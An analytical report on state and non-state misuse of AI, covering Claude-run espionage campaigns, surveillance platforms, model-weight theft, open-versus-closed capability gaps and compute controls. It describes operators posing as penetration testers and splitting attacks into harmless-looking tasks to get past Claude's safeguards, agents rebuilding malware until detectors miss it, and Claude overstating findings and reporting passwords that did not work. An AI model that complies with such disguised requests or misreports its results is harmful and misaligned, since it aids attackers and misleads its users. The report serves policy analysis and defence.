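More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but *No shortcuts*, Nakayama's (2023) review of a book by the security scholar Max Smeets, gives only five examples of states that actively conduct operations: the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. According to Carnegie Endowment (2022), even the strongest states struggle to turn hacking into battlefield victories, as Russia found in Ukraine.

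*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides what a cyber force needs into people, exploits (ways to use a flaw in software), tools, infrastructure and organisation. Smeets considers people the most important. Many of them are not hackers, because a cyber force also needs linguists, analysts who understand the target country, strategists, lawyers and sometimes spies on the ground. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic collected information that the United States and Israel used to update and install the virus.

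Smeets thinks commentators exaggerate the importance of software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Attackers can often use known flaws, because makers and customers are slow to fix them. Makers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days just to produce a fix. Infrastructure gets less attention than it deserves. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on servers and other infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 American election. Serious forces also build simulated networks to practise on.

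### State hackers who rent AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group rented access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

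The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the network, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it, then stopped until a person approved the next step. In one example, finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of the operator's. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

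If people still did 10 to 20 per cent of the work, each person could handle at most five to ten times as many intrusions as before. The real gain was smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic gives no estimate of how the group would have done without AI, and it published no technical evidence that outsiders could use to check who was responsible.

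The group could have run a Chinese open-weight model without any American company watching. It probably chose Claude because Claude was better at the work, and Anthropic could close the group's accounts but not arrest anyone. The group did lose its secrecy when Anthropic warned the victims and described the method publicly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator rented Claude and targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The operator also stole a complete software kit for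 a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it functioned. Gilli and Gilli consider this kind of copying difficult, and there is no evidence yet that it produced a working Russian drone.

Another Russian operation used Claude to run a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator used it to write daily pro-Russian items, draft contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the president and to Russia, score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The operation had fully adopted the model, since it relied on it to manage staff as well as to write content.

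The same publication describes a Chinese-speaking group that attacked or probed roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group gathered material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic doesn't say the state directed it, and the group carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims in China. The case fits Ding's argument about broad skills well. A country that trains many students in computer security has many people who can use AI this way, whether or not the government asks them to.

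Taken together, these cases suggest which of Smeets's requirements AI eases.

| Requirement | What AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| People | Most of the technical work in the 2025 campaign | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Exploits | Found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month for the Hunan group | Set up the research and used the results |
| Tools | Rebuilt the Russian operator's malware after detection | Refined the instructions that the agents followed |
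| Infrastructure | Registered web addresses and set up servers for the Russian operator | Obtained the accounts and paid for them |
| Organisation | Kept records that let another operator take over | Decided what the spying was for |

The last requirement seems the hardest to automate. Smeets gives the example of American hackers who wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy. Legal review also takes time, but only in governments that submit to it, so AI may speed up less scrupulous governments more. More states will probably be able to spy through computers, but sabotage timed to support a military plan will probably remain limited to a few.

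Anthropic examined 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, the ability to coordinate AI agents, now distinguishes dangerous users from the rest better than technical skill does. This helps well-organised states, but it also makes them harder to identify, because a lone hacker can now produce the sophisticated work that investigators used to take as a sign of a state.

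North Korea has used AI mainly to earn money. Its government places technical workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and takes their wages. An August 2025 threat report from Anthropic described workers who relied on Claude to pass interviews and do the job, and who apparently couldn't write code or professional English without it. The scheme was already well established, but Pyongyang used to need years to train each worker, so AI eased a shortage of workers.

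### Armies and their suppliers

China's army has experimented with American open-weight models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a system called ChatBIT, which Reuters reported on that November. They had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company couldn't take back copies that had already been downloaded. The researchers didn't say whether any unit used ChatBIT, so it is evidence only of a trial.

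Good Chinese models have since made Meta's less necessary. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese model with openly released weights. Procurement notices are stronger evidence of adoption than research papers because they show that a buyer has a budget and a purpose, but they don't show that soldiers use the system every day.

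People who build tools for China's security services get AI in more than one way. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were debugging a program with ChatGPT. The program was designed to monitor Western social media for protests about China, and the users said they supplied the results to Chinese authorities. The program itself appeared to run on Llama, so closing the accounts would have slowed its further development but not stopped it from running.

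Israel's armed forces have also combined building AI with buying it. In 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence branch, was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. They also reported that it stored vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September 2025 Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first report.

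So depending on a supplier is a risk even for a close ally of the supplier's government, though this interruption apparently did little harm. Other companies sold similar storage, and Israel had the money and engineers to switch. A poorer state that depended on one foreign provider would have more trouble replacing it. The United States has spread its risk across several companies. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

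### Surveillance at home

A surveillance platform called Lakana 360 monitored about 25 million SIM cards across all three mobile operators in Mali, one of the world's poorest countries. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes that a single consultant in the capital, who worked with Mali's state intelligence service, built it by using Claude to do the engineering. The platform bypassed a legal requirement for a court order before operators disclosed certain records. It ran on local models on the government's side, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

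Mali has little civilian industry and few trained engineers, so it should have been a late adopter. It was able to build a surveillance system because the task was narrow, the government could compel phone companies to cooperate, and Claude did most of the programming. Foreign companies have sold such systems to governments like Mali's for years, so Claude may mainly have lowered the price and made the government less reliant on a vendor.

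In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Few other organisations are known to have changed this much to use AI. The case suggests that a bureaucracy can adopt AI quickly when its leaders want the result and can overrule staff who would lose their jobs.

Iranian operators distributed a harmful browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks. Anthropic also found someone impersonating an activist by cloning his account and holding live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. A fluent model makes this kind of deception easier because the impersonator no longer has to write every reply.

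Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't change whom governments target. It may not change the kinds of people they target, but it can increase the number. A police force that can investigate thousands of people a month doesn't have to ignore most of a dissident's friends and relatives, as one with a hundred analysts does.

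### Stealing a model's weights

A state that can't build a leading model and doesn't trust a supplier could steal one. RAND's five-tier scale of would-be thieves, from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, shows what each kind could put into an operation:

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
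| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

A state has resources beyond its budget. An intelligence agency can recruit an employee, intercept equipment on its way to a data centre or threaten an engineer's family, and its staff needn't fear arrest at home. A gang could raise $10 million for an operation more easily than it could acquire these powers.

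Stealing a model would be cheap for a state, even at a billion dollars. OpenAI spent five times that on research compute in 2024, and the thief would also benefit from the developer's failed experiments. Developers can't monitor how a stolen model is used, just as they can't with a downloaded one.

A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in 2026 and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. The attacker wanted access to the model, which should have been easier to get than its weights. One failure doesn't prove that all gangs would fail, and RAND's categories count human labour, which AI agents now replace. If one person with agents can do the work of ten, gangs will be able to carry out some attacks that now require a state agency, unless developers' defences improve as fast.

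A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it and people to maintain it, and it wouldn't learn how to train the next one. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so most states also have little reason to risk a diplomatic crisis by stealing a model when they could soon download one as good. Theft makes most sense for a state in an urgent contest with a rival, especially if the developer has withheld the model from the public. Distillation would be less risky, but it produces only an imitation of the original model.

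### Passing capability to armed groups

States can also give AI to armed groups they sponsor. Iran's drones are the best precedent. Hezbollah flew one over northern Israel in 2004, and after Israel shot down another in 2012, Hezbollah's leader said Iran had designed it and his men had assembled it. In Yemen, the Houthis used a drone called the Qasef-1, which Conflict Armament Research found in 2017 to be nearly identical to an Iranian model.

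Iran shared drones with Hezbollah and the Houthis because they fought its enemies at a distance, which let Tehran deny responsibility. It could also supply useful drones without giving away its best weapons, and groups that depended on Iranian parts had to stay on good terms with Tehran. Assembling the drones locally made smuggling easier and gave the groups practical skill. As with al-Qaeda's visit to Hezbollah, the teaching probably mattered as much as the equipment.

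Sponsors tend to withhold weapons that could bring severe retaliation or whose use they can't control. Syria supported Hezbollah for decades while holding a large chemical arsenal, but there is no good public evidence that it gave the group any of those weapons. A group may also start a war that its sponsor doesn't want, or later turn against the sponsor.

Governments are reluctant to share hacking tools even with allies. In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets warns states that are setting up cyber commands not to expect much help from their allies. An exploit can lose its value for everyone once a victim discovers it, so a state that shares one with a careless partner may no longer be able to use it, and sharing one with an armed group would be riskier still.

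Model weights are harder for a sponsor to control than missiles. A sponsor can ration missiles and withhold spare parts, but a group that has a model's weights can copy them indefinitely, pass them on or use them against the sponsor. A cautious government could instead run the model on its own servers and give the group an account. It could then monitor or close the account, as commercial developers can with their customers' accounts, though the group might resent being watched.

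AI assistance is harder to trace than a drone. Investigators can compare parts from a drone's wreckage with those in an Iranian factory, but a battle plan written with a model leaves no similar physical evidence. A sponsor that worries mainly about retaliation might therefore share AI more freely than weapons.

Armed groups may not need to ask a state for AI help. In 2026 The Next Web reported that a cell in northern Yemen had used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for rockets and missiles. The Houthis control most of the north, which suggests a link with them but doesn't establish one. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Such a group can rent programming help, but it still needs motors, sensors, a test range and someone who understands why a test failed, all of which a state sponsor can supply.

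## When an open model is good enough

A stronger model than Claude would have been little extra help to the cell in northern Yemen, because its rocket required more than code, and a weaker model might have written equally useful code. If a model that anyone can download is good enough for a harmful user, a developer that refuses requests and closes accounts can only delay that user.

A model is good enough for a task when a stronger one wouldn't improve the result by more than the extra cost of using it. An actor should prefer the stronger model only if

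V × (p_s − p_w) > extra cost

V is the value of success, and p_s and p_w are the probabilities of success with the stronger and the weaker model. The extra cost includes the risk that the stronger model's developer reports the user. Suppose an extortionist hopes to get $50,000 from a victim, and the stronger model costs $2,000 more, mostly because of that risk. If the stronger model raises the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, it adds only $500 to the expected gain, so the weaker model is good enough. If it raises the chance from 10 to 40 per cent, it adds $15,000.

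### Fixed bars and rising bars

Some tasks require only a fixed level of performance. Translating a ransom note is one, and so is routine planning, since the distance to a target and the fuel needed to reach it don't change when a new model comes out. CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important terrorist uses of AI, and making a competent leaflet or video also requires only a fixed level of performance. Once an open model reaches the level a task requires, its users have that capability permanently, because nobody can take the file back.

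Attackers need increasingly capable models when their targets also use AI for defense. If a company uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software, the remaining flaws are fewer and harder to find, so a model that could have been used to break in may find nothing a few months later. An attacker whose model is months behind the company's may then fail.

Many harmful jobs combine a task of fixed difficulty with one that gets harder as defenses improve. Making propaganda is the first kind of task, and getting it past a platform's filters is the second. A scammer's message only has to sound human, but the payment has to get past the bank's fraud detection, which keeps improving.

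However, the capability an attacker needs rises only as fast as the particular victim's defences improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers used it to turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix helps to show where the flaw was, so an attacker who can act before the victim updates doesn't need to be cleverer than the best defenders. An old model is probably fast enough against a firm that installs updates months late.

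### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a length of time, by looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

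A single comparison like this is unreliable. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5.1, released the previous November, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi. Averages over several models are more reliable. The average lag of four months in 2026 amounts to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates use other tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of closed models on prominent benchmarks at less than a year. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those whose questions are public from those whose questions are secret. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured hacking ability alone in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

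| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
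| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The rows can't be read as a trend, because the tests and the models differ, but in all of them the lag is a matter of months. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network with about 20 machines, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. An attack on that network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

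Tests of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, show that a lag of months can matter a lot on hard tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the results in July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

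Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models managed six or seven out of ten. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance each time has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeated attempts are also cheaper with open models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. So an inferior model may be good enough against a network that nobody watches. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a real defender who noticed the first attempt might well block the other nine.

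### Why the measured gap can mislead

Some tests make open models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI has some evidence that open-model developers train harder for the well-known benchmarks, which would make the gap between open and closed models seem too small. The difference between public and private benchmark results in the LessWrong post fits this explanation.

Whether an open model is good enough also depends on the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI judged the same model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own figures, which showed GLM-5.3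 beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailing both at turning flaws into attacks. Finding a known flaw is easier than turning one into an attack, so the best models have less room to outperform others on a test of it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness with attacks. American developers block many requests for attack code, so if Moonshot trained on a rival's outputs, it may have collected few good examples of such code.

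The tests also understate how useful open models are to a criminal. CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account has to deal with those safeguards. Open models' safeguards hindered testers much less. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI simply asked again. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. For somebody who can't register, the relevant gap is between an open model and the closed model they can use, with its refusals. That gap may be very small, and on some tasks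 the open model may be ahead.

Release dates also don't show when anyone starts to do harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the lag between releases, the time an actor needs to find a substitute, and the time until an attack or a defence is in use. A state agency might switch to a new open model within days, while an insurgent group might not hear about it for a year.

### Whether cheap models catch up

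Fogelson and colleagues, who proved that a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, begin with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better chips and methods. The gap between the two developers is

gap = A × M^(−α) − A × F^(−α)

M is the effective compute of the developer on a fixed budget, F is the frontier developer's effective compute, and A and α are constants. Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows, so their difference does too.

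The gap can take a long time to narrow. Suppose both developers start level, M grows tenfold a year, F grows thirtyfold, and α is 0.15. The gap then widens for more than two years and takes more than six years from the start to fall back to half its peak. A government worried about the next few years would see the frontier pulling away for much of that time.

Loss is also hard to connect with anything a criminal wants. Measures closer to real use can give opposite answers about the same pair of models. Take a task with n steps, all of which must succeed, and let ε be the chance of an error at each step. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task that the model finishes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. Now suppose both models become ten times as reliable, and the closed one always makes half as many errors as the open one:

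| | Open model now | Closed model now | Open model later | Closed model later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of finishing a 10-step task | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Longest task finished half the time | 34 steps | 69 steps | 346 steps | 693 steps |

The closed model's lead on the ten-step task shrinks from nearly nine percentage points to one, but its lead in the length of task it can complete grows from 35 steps to 347. A commander who wants a short plan checked should therefore lose interest in the closed model, while a hacker who wants an agent to run an entire intrusion unsupervised has more reason than before to want it.

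A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, but in a match between two programs, more computing power can still win. Similarly, an open model may be good enough to fool a person, but a scammer who has to fool a bank's AI may still benefit from a more powerful model.

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't apply to contests in which only the order matters. If the first side to find a flaw gets all the benefit, a tiny lead may be enough. The framework also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more when a skill spreads, because the two sides need different abilities. It assumes that new methods spread through the whole industry, but followers will catch up more slowly if the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

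Most harmful actors train no models themselves and depend on those that others give away. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, these actors would keep today's models but fall further behind each month, however cheap training became. Their models would remain good enough for tasks whose requirements stay the same, but would gradually become useless in some contests against improving opponents.

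### What it takes to switch

Boko Haram's AI units and most of the known plotters used mainstream chatbots, and a Chinese state group ran its spying campaign on Claude. These cases do not fit the expectation that harmful actors would prefer open models if those models are only months behind and rarely refuse. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch and block them there.

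This evidence is somewhat lopsided, because companies that run closed models can see and report misuse of their own services, while nobody is in a position to see misuse of a downloaded model. Juelich's interviews don't have this problem, and they also point to commercial services. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A chatbot on a phone fits that description better than a model running on a server that somebody has to maintain.

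Price is not much of an obstacle to using an open model. Suppose a gang loses $500 in work and replacement costs each time a provider closes one of its accounts. At the rental prices assumed earlier, 20 hours a month on an eight-chip server would cost $240 to $480. A gang that loses one account a month would save money by switching, if the open model worked as well. Gangs that stay with closed models probably do so because those models are better, because the gangs lose accounts less often, or because nobody in the gang wants to run a server.

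The hardware needed depends on the size of the model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, its weights fill about 370 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times what a top gaming card holds. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and needs about 160 gigabytes with the same compression, which fits on an expensive desktop computer. The blogger jyn claims in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night. This claim is roughly right for a fraud ring in a city, but much less so for a camp without reliable electricity.

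The skill needed varies even more. Free programs let a beginner run a small model on a laptop in a few clicks. Running a large one takes someone comfortable with servers, and fine-tuning also requires suitable data and the ability to tell whether the model has improved. A hosting company can take over the server work, but the user gives up some secrecy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, argues that such demands concentrate the risk from the largest models among well-resourced actors.

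The same framework gives the best reason to doubt this. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. Only one team anywhere in the world has to do this difficult work once, and its motive doesn't matter. Everyone else then only has to cover the cost of running the model, which falls with each smaller version.

Refusals and bans are therefore most likely to push a group to open models if it sends many suspicious requests and has one technically able member. Many criminal gangs fit this description, and some forum members and some of the attackers behind the autumn rise were already using open models. Armed groups also have reason to switch because a model on a laptop needs no internet connection, so it gives off no signal for an air force to trace. If small models become good enough for repairs and planning, an open model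 will be the more convenient option as well as the more secret one. A lone attacker with a few questions gains the least from switching and will probably try another chatbot instead.

### Testing a model before its release

A developer that publishes weights has to predict how dangerous the model could become after other people modify it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They fine-tuned it on tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking contests. After this training, it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. The researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much.

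Zhang points out that gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The top models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores should be interpreted with caution, because a written test can measure only the part of tacit knowledge that people can put into words. Answering such questions correctly would not have given Aum Shinrikyo's biologists a feel for growing bacteria.

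OpenAI's method measures marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already get. This is a sensible standard for a single release, since a model that only repeats what is freely available does little new harm. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raise the best open model's score by two points, the score rises by twenty points, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little.

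Even a thorough test leaves open which attacker the developer has in mind. A model might not help a novice with little time or equipment, yet still save a state laboratory months of work. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang proposes that developers describe the adversary on his six scales before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. A developer then can't dismiss worrying results by deciding afterwards that only an unrealistically skilled attacker could have produced them. Zhang considers this most urgent for open-weight models, because their developers can't correct a mistake after release.

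A profile also makes test results easier to interpret. To learn what a novice could do, testers should have a beginner question a version that fits on a laptop. For a state laboratory, they should fine-tune the full model and give it to experts. But actors share what they make, so a test of what novices can do with the original model will miss the altered copy that a professional publishes a month later. A careful developer would assume that the novice starts with the most dangerous version anyone is likely to produce.

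### The case for and against open release

Most people who download open models have ordinary reasons. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a company can build on a model without worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues say that speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model themselves when no large developer would do it for them, and that open weights spread control of AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims and do some safety research that would otherwise be impossible. AISI warns about the risks of open models but relies on them for part of its work.

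Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can also adapt open models and run them on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, which makes them less dependent on a few closed providers. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and control the systems under attack, so they can search their software for flaws before publishing it. He also points out that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so defenders have more to gain. This is most convincing for large software companies, since a small firm that never installs updates won't use an open model to look for its own weaknesses either.

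In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early that autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had become public, since GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had happened. He reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a rush of critical flaws in October. He still largely believed that open release would speed up attacks without causing a disaster, but he said he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

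The NCSC's November account of the rise in attacks supports the milder half of his argument. The rise began in September, soon after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, so it is no longer true that little has happened. The attack program ARTEX spread at the same time, which makes it impossible to say how much any one model contributed. But ordinary good practice would have stopped most of the attacks, so they don't amount to a catastrophe. This experience is a poor guide to biology, where society can't fix a vulnerability with a software update.

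Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models has made it pointless to debate whether to withhold closed ones. That seems right for tasks that require a fixed level of capability, but it goes too far for contests between attackers and defenders. In July, the best open model that AISI and CAISI had tested couldn't take full control in any of 41 cases in which the leading closed models succeeded about half the time, so restricting the closed models still denied attackers some capability. The restriction gave defenders months to repair flaws, and the value of that time depends on how many they repaired.

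Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues propose widening access in tiers as a developer shows that a model is safe. Websites can remove dangerous models, which hinders casual users but not anyone who already has a copy. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data more durable, because users can't recover knowledge the model never had, though they can still supply it in the prompt. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, since much of what makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at writing software.

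Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. That gave the partners time to find flaws and perhaps to write fixes. But their customers had almost no time to install any fixes, since most businesses, at least in Britain, have no policy of installing updates within two weeks.

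## What controls on computing power can reach

Compute controls are rules that limit or monitor who gets AI chips or large amounts of computing power. They may hold back many dangerous users at once, depending on how each user gets AI. A government that limits a developer's access to chips can delay the developer's next model by months, whether or not the developer agrees. By comparison, Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Controls could even affect criminals who download open models for free, because training those models takes thousands of chips.

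### Why governments control chips

The standard argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, just as anyone can copy a finished model. Chips have four properties that make them easier to control:

- They are detectable. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that consume a great deal of power.
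- They are excludable. A supplier can refuse to deliver a physical object to a particular buyer, which is much harder with a file.
- They are quantifiable. Officials can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform.
- Few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

Sastry and colleagues listed possible measures, from compulsory reports on large training runs to chips that won't start a risky run unless several parties approve it. The nineteen coauthors didn't agree on which would be desirable. They acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken the controls, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that buyers would try to evade the rules. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Nearly every criminal, armed group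 and lone attacker works at that scale, so the original case for compute controls excluded most of them.

### What has become law and what has lapsed

Export licences are the most developed control on computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield's description of these rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, loosened the rules in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China with a review of each case. In May BIS took a stricter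 line on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that these subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate.

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a rule applies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, which the developer must assess and reduce.

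The United States also tried to control the models themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which would not have covered a model that anyone could download. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework also sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, with eighteen close allies in the top tier and caps on imports for most of the rest. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

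Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest proposal would also license or monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s make up two of the eight-chip servers that a gang could rent for $24 to $48 an hour, so the rule would cover some criminal groups, along with a great many universities and small companies.

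Reporting by cloud providers and tracking of chips have advanced least. The January 2026 rule contains a little of both. Exporters of H200-class chips must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also show that the total computing power they send won't exceed half of what they ship to US customers.

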